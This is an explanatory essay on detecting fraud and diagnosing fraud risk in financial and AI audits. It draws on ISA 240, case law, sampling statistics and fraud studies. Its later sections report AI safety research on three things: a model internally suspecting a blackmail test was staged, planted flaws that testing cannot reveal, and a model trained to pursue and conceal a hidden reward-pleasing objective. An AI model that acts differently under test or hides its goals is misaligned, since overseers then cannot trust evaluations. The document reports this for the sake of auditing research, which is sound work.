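# Detection and Diagnosis in Auditing: Looking for Wrongdoing and Mapping What Makes It Possible

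## What auditors do, and what they owe the public on fraud

Where fraud is possible, an auditor can take on two tasks, detection and diagnosis. Detection is the search for signs that someone has committed or is committing fraud, such as a forged invoice or a payment to a nonexistent supplier. Diagnosis is the mapping of the conditions that would let someone commit fraud, whether or not any sign of it has turned up. For instance, an auditor might ask which employees can alter a record without approval or without leaving a trace. *The AI-Fraud Diamond* (Zweers, Dey and Bhaumik, 2025) draws this distinction for audits of artificial intelligence (AI) systems and argues that such audits need both. Financial auditors have done some of each for decades, mostly under other names, and much of the vocabulary comes from their standards and court cases.

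### Audits, assurance and fraud

An audit is an independent examination of something against stated criteria, and it ends in an opinion. In a financial audit, the auditor examines a company's annual accounts against accounting rules. The company's managers prepare the accounts, and the auditor checks them for shareholders, lenders and others who cannot do so themselves. In an AI audit, the auditor might examine a hiring system against discrimination law, or a chatbot against its developer's published safety commitments.

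Financial auditors offer reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning no false or missing item big enough to affect what a reader decides. The main international rule on fraud is International Standard on Auditing 240 (ISA 240). Its revised text, which appears in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), describes reasonable assurance as "a high, but not absolute, level of assurance". The assurance is not absolute partly because auditors test samples. "You won't be able to look at 100% of the transactions", one auditor told Zweers and colleagues. Auditors also lack an investigator's legal powers to seize documents or interrogate people, as staff of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the standard, noted in its *Basis for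 Conclusions* (2025).

Fraud and error can leave the same wrong number in the accounts, but fraud is deliberate. ISA 240 defines it as an intentional act that uses deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage. A clerk who types 10,000 instead of 1,000 has made an error if it was an accident, but has committed fraud if it was done to cover a theft. The auditor may identify or suspect fraud, but the courts decide whether it happened in law. Fraud is harder to find than error because the person responsible is usually trying to hide it.

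The line between fraud and error is harder to draw with AI systems. Zweers and colleagues imagine a healthcare billing system that learns, without instruction, that exaggerated diagnoses bring faster approvals and higher payments. They call this overbilling algorithmic fraud. Under the auditors' definition it is an error, at least until somebody notices the pattern and chooses to leave it running. An auditor who finds the overbilling still has to determine whether it is fraud or error.

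### Controls, and the people who can get round them

ISA 240 gives the primary responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud to an organisation's management and to those who oversee management, such as a board of directors. They rely on internal controls, which are the rules, checks and technical barriers that prevent or catch errors and misconduct. For example, a company can help prevent fraud by barring the employee who enters a supplier's bank details from also approving payments to that supplier. Someone who handles no cash can also compare the cash book with the bank statement each month to catch errors or misconduct that have already occurred.

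A judgment in the casebook *Accountants' Legal Responsibility* held an auditor negligent for not making a simple comparison that would have exposed a fraud. In the 1930s the treasurer of Flint, Michigan, collected overdue taxes, kept some of the money and altered the city's tax rolls so that the books balanced. The alterations were crude, and the ink did not match. The assessor's office held a second set of rolls that the treasurer had not touched, but the city's auditor never looked at them. The judge found that an auditor who totalled both sets would have seen the discrepancies immediately.

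Managers can often use their authority to bypass a control, which auditors call override. A finance director, for example, can often order a subordinate to post an entry, or grant an exception to a rule that everyone else must follow. Because managers so often have this power, an auditor is more likely to miss fraud by management than fraud by employees. ISA 240 therefore requires the auditor to treat override as a fraud risk in every audit, however trustworthy the managers seem.

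### From the watchdog to the revised ISA 240

It was unclear in Victorian Britain how hard an auditor had to look for fraud. *Lessons of auditors' responsibilities* (Chandler, 1996) recounts that a leading textbook of 1892 recorded no agreement among accountants, and that two Court of Appeal rulings soon afterwards appeared to settle the question. The one people still quote is the Kingston Cotton Mill case of 1896.

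The mill's manager had overstated the quantity and value of its cotton and yarn at the end of four successive years, to make a struggling company look prosperous. The auditors took the stock figures from the manager and marked them in the balance sheet "as per manager's certificate". Other books recorded how much cotton the mill had bought and how much yarn it had sold. Had the auditors put these together with the stock figures, they would have seen that the stock could not be right. A lower court ordered them to repay the dividends that the company had paid out on the strength of the false accounts, and the Court of Appeal reversed the order. An auditor, Lord Justice Lopes held, "is a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", and may assume that trusted employees are honest. (The phrase was not his own: Chandler (1998), in *Exploring the pedigree of the watchdog metaphor*, traces it to an expression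 already in common use.)

The ruling was less lenient than it sounds when quoted. Lopes added that an auditor who finds anything suspicious must "probe it to the bottom"; otherwise, ordinary care was enough. Lord Justice Lindley also gave some weight to conditions. He reasoned that a cashier's own account of the cash he has handled would need checking, but that the mill manager had no apparent conflict between his interest and his duty. This was a generous view of the manager, given that the mill was in trouble.

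In the United States, a series of scandals pushed auditors further towards examining the conditions that make fraud possible. Five accounting bodies sponsored the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting (1987), usually called the Treadway Commission after its chairman, to identify the causes of false financial reporting. Its members concluded that the pressures and opportunities present in numerous enforcement cases exist to some extent in every company. They put the main responsibility on companies' top managers and gave outside auditors a "crucial, but secondary role". They also tried to measure the extent of fraud but gave up because they found no way to count undetected cases. The sponsors, known together as COSO, published a general framework for internal control in 1992.

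At Enron and WorldCom, senior executives manipulated the accounts and outside auditors failed to expose it. Partly in response, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued a new fraud standard, *SAS 99*, in October 2002. Auditors were now to look for fraud risks at the outset, before any sign of fraud had appeared. The Journal of Accountancy explained that they would have to gather much more information about these risks than before, and that the members of each audit team would have to hold a brainstorming session.

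Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in the same year, went further for companies listed in the United States. Managers must report each year on whether their controls over financial reporting work, and at the larger companies the outside auditor must give a separate opinion on them. This work is in effect diagnosis, because an auditor who finds a material weakness, a flaw serious enough that a significant misstatement could go uncaught, must report the controls as ineffective even if every figure in the accounts is correct. The Act also created a regulator for these auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under its *AS 2401*, they owe reasonable assurance against misstatement from fraud as well as error.

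The IAASB unanimously approved its revision of ISA 240 in March 2025 and published it that July. The revised standard applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2025), so for a company that reports by calendar year, it will first apply to the 2027 accounts. It requires auditors to stay alert both for conditions that are fraud risk factors and for signs of fraud itself.

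The consultation reopened some of the arguments of 1896. Several respondents wanted the standard to state that auditors are not responsible for detecting fraud. The IAASB refused, reasoning that the duty to give reasonable assurance against material misstatement includes a duty to detect misstatement that comes from fraud. It also deleted a sentence that had allowed auditors to accept records as genuine unless they had reason to doubt them, along with references to the auditor's belief in management's honesty. Lopes had allowed auditors to make much the same assumptions.

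These deletions change less than they might seem to. Auditors still have no obligation to design tests specifically to find forgeries, and the idea behind the deleted sentence remains in a companion standard, ISA 200. The board also rejected a proposal to require a "suspicious mindset" because it wanted to keep ordinary audits distinct from forensic ones. Lindley had similarly objected to the notion that an auditor is bound to be suspicious. The audit firm Forvis Mazars warned in its comments on the revision that the public might expect auditors' work to change more than it would. For US private companies, the AICPA's *New Auditing Standard Clarifies and Enhances CPAs' Responsibilities Relating to Fraud* (2026) announced a similar standard, which takes effect for periods ending on or after 15 December 2028 and leaves the auditor's basic objective unchanged.

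### The parts of an AI system, and what an auditor may see of them

Fraud in companies has been moving into computer systems, according to four auditors from two large firms interviewed by Zweers and colleagues. They described people who might once have forged a document now exploiting access rights, overriding controls or changing a system's configuration, often without leaving clear traces. Four interviews can't show how large this trend is, but they do suggest where to look. In an AI system, a person could alter at least seven things, and a change to any of them counts here as interference.

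| Part | What it is | An example of interference |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples from which the system learns | Someone adds false records that favour one supplier |
| Training code | The programs that turn the data into a working model | An engineer changes which results the training rewards |
| Weights | The numbers, often billions of them, that training produces and that determine the model's outputs | Someone swaps in a different version of the model |
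| System prompt | Standing instructions that the operator places ahead of each user's request | An employee adds an instruction that users never see |
| Filters | Separate checks that block certain requests or answers | An administrator switches them off for one customer |
| Deployment settings | Choices about how the system runs, such as the score above which it approves a loan | A manager lowers the score to raise approvals |
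| Logs | Records of what the system did and who changed it | Someone deletes the entries for one afternoon |

Not every system has all seven parts; a credit-scoring model, for instance, has no system prompt. Unlike the other parts, logs can be edited without changing how the system behaves, but editing them affects what an outsider can later reconstruct.

How much of this an outside auditor can examine depends on the access the developer grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines the usual terms. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the system inputs and study the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also read the model's weights, observe its internal activity as it runs, and train it further to check for dormant harmful abilities. Grey-box access gives part of the white-box view. Outside-the-box access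 covers the material around the model, including source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests.

Black-box access is the weakest basis for a fraud audit. Auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they will probably miss a hidden rule that acts only in rare cases. They cannot test the filters separately from the model, and a developer who knows the questions in advance can fix those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Yet Casper and colleagues reported that, as of January 2024, developers who let outsiders examine their leading systems were known to have granted only black-box access and limited documentation.

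White-box access reveals far more about the model, but only as it stands on the day of the audit. To learn who has changed the model, the auditor needs outside-the-box material. Zweers and colleagues consider such material especially powerful in fraud work because it may expose questionable data practices or a gap between a company's claims about its system and what the system can do. Records of who changed what also count as outside-the-box material, although Casper and colleagues do not name them in their definition.

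A manager at a lender could lower the approval score for a month, approve a batch of bad loans and restore the old score before the auditor arrives. The system would then answer every test query normally, and its weights would never have changed. The loan files might still show what the manager did, and so might the settings log, unless the manager can also edit the log.

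## Signs of wrongdoing and conditions for it

A sign of wrongdoing is an observation that is more likely if wrongdoing has taken place, such as an entry in the lender's settings log showing that the manager temporarily changed the approval score. A condition for wrongdoing is a standing circumstance that makes it easier, more tempting or easier to excuse, such as the manager's ability to change the score alone and edit the log. An auditor who knows only the condition cannot tell whether the manager ever took advantage of it.

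### The definitions

Zweers and colleagues define detection as searching for "overt signs of wrongdoing". Their definition of diagnosis has two parts. The auditor maps the conditions under which suspicious behaviour could occur, and identifies conditions or circumstances "that signal the potential for fraud". They give three examples of what to look at:

- whether someone could interfere with the system without anyone noticing or without needing permission
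- the pressures or incentives that shape the system's deployment
- how people justify development decisions

At the lender, the auditor might ask who can change the approval score, whether the manager's bonus depends on the number of loans approved, and how the team justified not requiring a second person's approval. These questions correspond to opportunity, pressure and rationalization, the three conditions auditors traditionally associate with fraud.

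The word "overt" in these definitions is too narrow, because a sign may stay hidden until someone looks for it, as the discrepancy between Flint's two sets of tax rolls did. "Signal" refers here only to the potential for wrongdoing, though it is easy to confuse with "sign". For example, if six engineers share one administrator password, any of them could change the model without the others knowing who did it, but the shared password is not evidence that any of them has done so.

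### Adding diagnosis to detection, or replacing it

Zweers and colleagues are inconsistent about whether diagnosis should supplement detection or replace it. In the body of their paper, they want auditors to perform diagnosis "next to detection", and the heading reads "From Detection Only to Diagnosis as Well". But in the abstract they argue for a shift from outcome-based checks to a more diagnostic approach, and in the closing section they describe their model as moving audit thinking "from outcome-based detection to structural diagnosis".

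On the addition reading, the lender's auditor would still do the usual searching, which might mean pulling a sample of loan files, rerunning some old applications through the system and comparing the results with the original decisions. The auditor would also list everyone who can change the score, the log or the model. This would take more time and technical skill than a search alone, and the lender would have to grant more access.

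On the replacement reading, the auditor would not open the loan files. The final opinion would cover how vulnerable the system is to manipulation, but not whether anyone has manipulated it. The auditor would find the manager's power over the log but miss the month of bad loans.

One reasonable argument for replacing detection is that if people can make a system's outputs look normal, an auditor who keeps testing outputs will find nothing and may wrongly take comfort from that. Young (2026) argues along these lines in *The Future of AI-Enhanced Fraud*. Young thinks people can now systematically design fraud to beat detection, and tells auditors to shift their focus "from results to processes" because financial statements may not show the fraud. But Young does not give up detection, and also advises auditors to look harder at statements that seem too clean, which amounts to treating excessive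 tidiness as a sign of wrongdoing.

The paper by Zweers and colleagues is better read as adding a map of conditions to the search for signs of wrongdoing than as replacing that search. They complain that existing research offers little guidance on how to audit AI systems for signs of fraud, and they consider it most important to know how to tell when manipulation is at play. An auditor cannot tell that from a map of conditions alone. The shift they call for may also be narrower than it sounds, because most of the outcome-based work they criticise consists of fairness audits and performance checks, which test a system's outputs for bias or poor results. An auditor could stop relying on those and still search for signs of fraud in change records, emails and loan files.

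The IAASB made a similar addition when it revised ISA 240. Under its 2024 draft, auditors had to stay alert only for circumstances that might indicate fraud. Some respondents wanted them to watch for fraud risk factors too, meaning events or conditions that indicate pressure, opportunity or rationalization. The IAASB agreed because these factors are often present where fraud occurs. It also refused to limit the original duty to frauds that might materially affect the accounts, because an auditor cannot judge the effect of a suspected fraud before looking into it.

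### The two lists in ISA 240

Financial auditors have separated signs from conditions for at least two decades, under other names. The IAASB's *The Auditor's Responsibility to Consider Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2004), an earlier version of ISA 240, had one appendix for fraud risk factors and another for circumstances that indicate the possibility of fraud. The revised standard keeps both, as Appendix 1 and Appendix 3. Many items in one appendix match items in the other, though the standard does not pair them.

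| Condition (Appendix 1) | Matching sign (Appendix 3) |
|---|---|
| Weak controls over computer event logs, including weak review of them | Someone has switched off controls or audit logs |
| A weak system for authorising and approving transactions | Approvals or authorising signatures are missing |
| Ineffective general controls over IT | The company cannot produce evidence that it tested this year's key program changes |
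| Incomplete or late reconciliations of assets | Reconciliations contain significant unexplained items |
| Stock that is small, valuable or in high demand | A significant amount of stock is missing |

Everything in the left-hand column could be true for years at a company where nobody steals. A jeweller, for example, always has small, valuable stock. ISA 240 states that fraud risk factors do not necessarily indicate fraud, although they have often been present where fraud has occurred. The items in the right-hand column are more specific, but they are not proof either, since an approval may be missing only because somebody was in a hurry.

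Auditors' duties under ISA 240 depend on which column an observation belongs in. When auditors find a risk factor, they judge whether it points to a risk of material misstatement. If it does, they examine the controls that address the risk and design tests in response, without needing to suspect anyone in particular.

When auditors suspect fraud, they must find out what happened, which ordinarily means asking managers at least one level above the people who appear to be involved. If the company has begun its own investigation or taken remedial action, the auditor must evaluate that too. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the partner in charge must then decide whether the audit needs further work. An allegation counts as suspected fraud as soon as it reaches the auditor, even if it later proves baseless.

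### How diagnosis differs from related work

The word "diagnosis" can mislead because in medicine and engineering it usually means explaining a problem that someone has already noticed. But an auditor can map the conditions for fraud at a company where nothing seems to be wrong, much as a doctor at a check-up notes that a healthy patient smokes. An engineer who investigates why an AI system has started giving strange answers is doing something closer to detection, since tampering is one possible explanation.

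Root-cause analysis examines many of the same things as diagnosis, such as approval rules and access rights, but it starts from a known event and works backwards. After a company has investigated a fraud, ISA 240 suggests that the auditor consider whether the investigation identified root causes and whether the remedy deals with them. The investigators know which weakness the culprit used, while an auditor doing diagnosis has to consider many possible routes, most of which nobody will take. Root-cause analysis can still inform diagnosis. If a cashier at one branch stole money by approving refunds without a second person's approval, the same arrangement at another branch is a condition worth noting, even if that branch's cashier is honest.

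Diagnosis describes the conditions that make wrongdoing possible, and prevention changes them. For example, an auditor diagnoses a weakness by reporting that the manager can edit the log, and the IT department then prevents its misuse by removing the manager's editing rights. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, separates the two in its 2015 guidance for agencies, *A Framework for Managing Fraud Risks in Federal Programs*. Under this guidance, managers first assess their fraud risks and then design controls to prevent, detect and respond to fraud, with an emphasis on prevention.

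GAO's *Combating Fraud* (2026) cites a review by the United Kingdom's Public Sector Fraud Authority, which found that preventive work returned around four times as much as reactive enforcement and compliance. Diagnosis alone does not produce that return, because identifying weaknesses saves no money until somebody fixes them. Detection can also prevent fraud because, as ISA 240 notes, people may decide not to commit it if they think they are likely to be caught and punished.

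General risk assessment is broader than diagnosis because it covers accidents as well as deliberate acts. In financial auditing it has its own standard, ISA 315, and the IAASB describes its revision of ISA 240 as applying a "fraud lens" to the ISA 315 procedures. In a general assessment of an AI system, auditors might estimate how likely an untested update is to break the model and how much damage that would do. In a diagnosis, they also consider who might gain from breaking it and whether that person could hide the change. The manager's right to edit the log is therefore much more important in a study of fraud than in a study of accidents.

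Respondents to the consultation on ISA 240 asked whether fraud risk factors are a subset of inherent risk factors, which auditors consider before taking the company's controls into account. The IAASB answered that they are not. Some factors are both, such as complexity, which can create an opportunity for fraud, but other fraud risk factors are weaknesses in the controls themselves.

### When one fact is both a sign and a condition

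Some facts appear in both Appendix 1 and Appendix 3 of ISA 240. Both list managers limiting an auditor's access to people or information, which Appendix 1 includes as part of a strained relationship with the auditor. Both also list managers leaving known control weaknesses unfixed, and employees' lifestyles. An employee who lives beyond their means may have a motive to steal, or may already be spending stolen money.

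Appendix 3 also lists evidence that employees have more access to systems and records than their duties require. This item looks out of place because excess access alone is an opportunity, which would fit well in Appendix 1. For example, nobody may have withdrawn an employee's old rights after a promotion. Excess access becomes a sign of wrongdoing if, for instance, the employee secretly granted it to themselves a week before a suspicious payment.

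The simplest way to classify such facts is by how the auditor uses them. A fact is a sign when the auditor uses it to determine whether someone has done wrong, and a condition when the auditor uses it to identify what would make wrongdoing possible, tempting or easy to excuse. The auditor can record the same fact as both and follow it up in two different ways.

Conditions for fraud can be evidence of it without being signs of it. If weak controls are more common at companies where fraud has occurred, then finding them makes it somewhat more likely that fraud has occurred. But weak controls are a possible cause of fraud, whereas a sign is a possible effect. To tell the two apart, it usually helps to ask whether the fact would still be there if nobody had done anything wrong. A forged approval is a sign because it wouldn't exist without wrongdoing, while the weak approval system would exist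 anyway and is therefore a condition.

That test doesn't settle every case. To interpret an employee's lifestyle, the auditor also needs to know when things happened. Debts that built up before the money went missing suggest financial pressure, while a new car bought soon afterwards may be a sign of wrongdoing.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the lender has no record of its settings for one afternoon. Appendix 3 of ISA 240 lists missing electronic evidence as a possible sign of fraud when its absence is inconsistent with the organisation's record-keeping practices or policies. If the lender's policy is to record every setting every hour, the gap is a sign, and the auditor should find out whether someone deleted the entries. If the lender has never logged its settings, the auditor can learn nothing about that day in particular from the missing record, but the lack of a log is still a serious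 condition because nobody could reconstruct what happened on any day.

Suppose an engineer shows that the disk was full that afternoon. The gap is then only weak evidence of deletion. But the system kept approving loans without recording its settings, and apparently nobody noticed. That condition remains, and a manager who knew about it could wait for the next full disk. If the lender installs a log that nobody can edit, it removes the condition from then on, but the records that would explain what happened that afternoon are still missing.

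An undocumented model update raises a similar problem. Zweers and colleagues include such updates among the ways fraud may appear in AI systems, and contrast them with the missing receipts of traditional fraud. They therefore treat the update as a sign of fraud, but the strength of that sign depends on how consistently the developers document their work. An undocumented update means very little at a start-up where nobody documents anything, but it needs explaining at a bank whose engineers documented the other forty updates that year. The auditor could compare the running model with the last documented version, find out who made the change, and check whether it favoured anyone.

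The developers' habits matter much less when the auditor looks for conditions that make wrongdoing possible. At both the start-up and the bank, someone has put a new version of the model into service without the required or expected record, so someone could probably do it again. The bank may have a written policy against this, but the policy evidently does not reliably prevent it. The update was not necessarily wrongful, since it may have been a routine repair by an engineer who forgot the paperwork.

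The last case is a manager who overrides a control for a good reason. For example, a company's payment system might require two approvals, and one of the two approvers might be in hospital on payday. The finance director tells a technician to release the wages on a single approval, writes down the reason and informs the board. This is not fraud, because there is no deception and no unjust advantage. Once the auditor has confirmed that the money went to real employees in the right amounts, the override is only a weak sign of wrongdoing.

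The director's ability to suspend the two-approval rule with one instruction to a technician is still a condition for wrongdoing. ISA 240 already requires auditors to assume that managers can override controls, but the auditor now knows one way this director can do it. The auditor can look for other occasions when the technician received such an instruction.

The company may still have reason to keep the power, because without it staff might go unpaid the next time an approver was ill. ISA 240 recognises that in some smaller organisations, a manager's personal authorisation can compensate for weak controls and reduce the risk of fraud by employees. It also warns that a single dominant manager creates favourable conditions for management to override controls, so the same power may increase the risk of fraud by the manager.

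Repetition could change how the auditor interprets the override. Appendix 1 lists disregard for controls, such as overriding them, among the attitudes that can accompany theft. Overriding a control in one well-documented emergency is not disregard, but if the director has declared ten emergencies in a year and the other approver was available for most of them, the auditor should find out where the money went.

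## What a search for wrongdoing can and cannot establish

To find out where the finance director's emergency payments went, the auditor has to search for signs of wrongdoing, and there may be too many payments to check every one. The auditor first chooses a sign that theft would probably leave, such as a payment to a bank account that belongs to no employee, then tests a sample of payments for it and draws inferences about the rest. If a tested payment went to such an account, the auditor has something definite to follow up. If every tested payment looks normal, it is harder to say what the auditor has learned.

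### What a clean result shows

The value of a clean result depends on how common the sign is and how many cases the auditor tests. Let p be the fraction of all cases that show the sign, and n the number of cases the auditor draws at random. Each draw misses the sign with probability 1 − p, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one instance is therefore:

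1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose an AI system misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 cases. An auditor who runs 1,000 tests has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999^1,000) of seeing it misbehave at least once. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs about 30,000 tests, the number n at which 0.9999^n falls to 0.05. In general, if a rare misbehaviour occurs with probability p in each test, a 95% chance of catching it takes about 3/p tests.

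| How often the system misbehaves | Chance of finding it in 100 tests | In 1,000 tests | In 10,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | about 30,000 |

If 1,000 tests find no misbehavior, the auditor can be 95% confident that the system misbehaves in fewer than about 3 of every 1,000 cases, but not that it never misbehaves. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the system handles a million requests a day, it misbehaves about 100 times a day, and most audits of 1,000 tests will find nothing.

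A good clue can help an auditor more than a bigger sample. Suppose the lender whose manager secretly lowered the approval score made 12,000 loans that year, including 12 bad ones that the manager pushed through in the month of the change. A random sample of 60 files from the year's loans has about a 6% chance of including a bad one. If the settings log shows when the score changed, and the auditor instead draws the 60 files at random from that month's 1,000 loans, the chance rises to about 52%.

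The formula also holds only if the auditor recognises misbehaviour whenever a test turns it up. If they recognise only half of the instances, 1,000 tests will expose a 1-in-10,000 fault about 5% of the time. False alarms are a separate problem, because the auditor has to investigate every alarm to find out whether it is real. If the auditor's check wrongly flags 1% of innocent cases, 1,000 tests will produce about ten false alarms and an average of 0.1 real instances, so nearly every alarm will be false.

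### When the wrongdoer can recognise a test

The auditor wants to know how often a system misbehaves in real use, but the p in the formula is the rate at which it misbehaves in tests. The two rates match only if the tests are a fair sample of real use. A wrongdoer who can tell tests from real use can behave well in every test and badly everywhere else. The lender's manager does this by restoring the old score before the auditor arrives. In that case p is zero, and the auditor will find nothing, however many tests they run.

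Some AI models can apparently recognise tests too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. The researchers applied it to a safety test in which Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer is about to retire it and is having an affair. The model did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the tool's translation of its internal activity included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

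Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the tool on 16 sets of tests. On ten of them, it found signs of such suspicion in more than 5% of the transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. These percentages are rough because the tool sometimes invents details, it flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and nobody can check directly what a model suspects. Still, the signs tended to become rarer when the researchers rewrote the tests to look more realistic, as one would expect if the tool was detecting something real.

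If a model suspects it is being tested, it may still behave as usual, but the auditor can no longer assume that the tests represent real use. Records of real use avoid part of this problem. The lender's manager approved the bad loans before the auditor chose which files to pull, so the files are informative as long as nobody has altered them.

Testing also has a theoretical limit. Cryptographers have proved that whoever trains a model can plant a flaw that no efficient test of its answers will reveal, provided that secure digital signatures are possible, as cryptographers generally assume. Investigators might still find the flaw another way, such as by reading a message in which the engineer who planted it discusses it.

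### How much fraud goes undetected

The Treadway Commission found no way to count undetected frauds. The economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated the share of frauds that go undetected, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor.

Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed companies in the United States. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, all of Andersen's clients came under suspicion, and they soon had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine their books closely. So did journalists and investors who bet against companies. The economists counted the frauds that had begun before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies.

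Suppose that 3% of the companies in each group were committing fraud, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, so 3% of them were caught. If 1% of the other companies were caught, ordinary scrutiny found one fraud in three. The estimated detection rate is the share of other companies caught divided by the share of former Andersen clients caught.

The economists made this calculation with four measures of misconduct:

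| Measure | Estimated share detected under ordinary scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Alleged securities fraud that auditors exposed | 0.29 |
| Corrections to published accounts, excluding clerical errors | 0.34 |
| All alleged securities fraud that led to shareholder lawsuits | 0.47 |
| Accounting cases brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission | 0.52 |

Their best estimate of the share of corporate fraud that is detected is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45, so about two-thirds goes undetected. The estimate combines the first two measures because new auditors were best placed to expose those kinds of misconduct. Lawsuits exposed alleged securities fraud at about 3.4% of large companies in an average year from 1998 to 2005. Dividing that figure by 0.33 suggests that about 10% were committing it.

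The method assumes that fraud had been equally common in both groups. The economists compared the groups on eight measures of fraud for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse, despite Andersen's reputation. They also repeated the main comparison for the two years after 2003, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and the gap between the groups disappeared.

The method also assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients. This is almost certainly false, but if some frauds stayed hidden, the true detection rate is even lower than one-third. The true rate is also lower if the Enron scandal led people to look harder at the other companies.

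The estimated detection rate could instead be too low. New auditors who were afraid of inheriting Andersen's mistakes may have demanded corrections that other auditors would have thought unnecessary, and part of the gap would then reflect stricter judgement. The counts are also small, as auditors exposed only 21 frauds across both groups. The lawsuits ended in settlements, so no court ruled on whether anyone had intended to deceive.

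The one-third figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for large American companies in the early 2000s. It should not be assumed to hold for other periods or kinds of fraud, let alone for AI systems. But even the highest of the four estimates implies that nearly half the misconduct went undetected.

### How known frauds come to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about frauds people committed against their own employers. Its latest report, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. A typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

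Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Internal audit found 15% and management review found 13%. External audit found only 2%, fewer than the 4% found by accident.

External auditors examined the accounts of 83% of the organisations, but they look for material misstatements, and most of these frauds were probably too small to cause one. About 90% of the cases involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets, with a median loss of $100,000. Only 6% involved false accounts, with a median loss of $1 million. The frauds that external auditors did find were typically more than twice as large as those revealed by tips. The 2% figure is therefore a poor measure of how well external auditors detect the frauds they are responsible for finding.

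The way the ACFE gathers its cases also affects the results. Each examiner described the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. The ACFE could use fewer than a quarter of the 10,276 responses. This method overrepresents large, solved cases and leaves out frauds that nobody discovered. Internal auditors made up 22% of the respondents and external auditors only 2%, which may also have raised internal audit's share of the detections.

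So the figures show that many known frauds were discovered because someone told the organisation where to look, but not that a tip line would expose 43% of all frauds. A tip, like the lender's settings log, can help an auditor by narrowing the search to a place where signs of wrongdoing are far more common. An auditor with a few spare hours might learn more by interviewing the lender's loan officers than by adding another 60 random files to the sample.

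### Why a bad output does not reveal intent

A search can also find something bad without showing whether anyone intended it. Suppose the lender's AI system approves an applicant who plainly cannot repay the loan. The manager may have lowered the approval score, an engineer may have accidentally mislabelled some training data, or the model may have made the sort of mistake that even a well-built model occasionally makes. The approval looks the same in each case. Running the application again might show whether the system repeats the decision, but not why it made it.

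A strange output can have an innocent cause. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their translation tool and found that the model persistently represented the user's first language as Russian. This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. An auditor who saw only the Russian reply could not have distinguished this mistake from deliberate tampering.

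A pattern of bad outputs is more informative than a single bad output. If all the unjustified approvals went to the manager's relatives, it would be hard to believe they were accidental. But a pattern can also arise without a plan. For instance, a model trained on a bank's past decisions may repeat the prejudices of the bank's loan officers, even if nobody at the bank wanted that.

When a person has tampered with a system, the evidence of their intent is mostly outside the model, in messages, change records and bank statements. An auditor does not need to understand billions of weights to read an email in which a manager asks a technician to lower a score and keep quiet about it. Zweers and colleagues argue that identifying intent becomes nearly impossible when complex, opaque systems make the decisions, but this is too pessimistic about cases of tampering.

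Opacity is a bigger obstacle when there is no such evidence, or when a model has learned a harmful behaviour nobody asked for, as when the healthcare system learned to overbill. White-box access may then help the auditor trace which parts of the model produce the behaviour, but that access alone will not show whether the company's managers knew about it.

### Finding a hidden objective

Researchers have tested whether auditors can trace a model's odd behaviour to its cause. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another tries to find it without being told what it is. Because the first group knows the answer, the researchers can measure how often the auditors succeed, which is rarely possible in real fraud cases.

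In 2025 Anthropic ran such a game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. During training, companies often use a second program, called a reward model, to score a model's answers. The researchers wrote documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Haiku on these documents, then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and conceal why. Its hidden objective was to do whatever reward models would score highly. An auditor might notice that the model put chocolate in an omelette, but this alone would not reveal the objective.

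*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions. Because only one team failed, the game cannot show that the lack of access caused the failure, but later attempts also relied heavily on the training data.

Human teams cannot play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), Anthropic researchers therefore gave the game to an AI agent that could use tools and investigate without supervision. The agent found the hidden objective in only 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

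Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the same model in 2026 and found that agents with their translation tool could identify the hidden objective without seeing any of the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then used the tool and found a reference to known reward-model biases. The tool requires white-box access.

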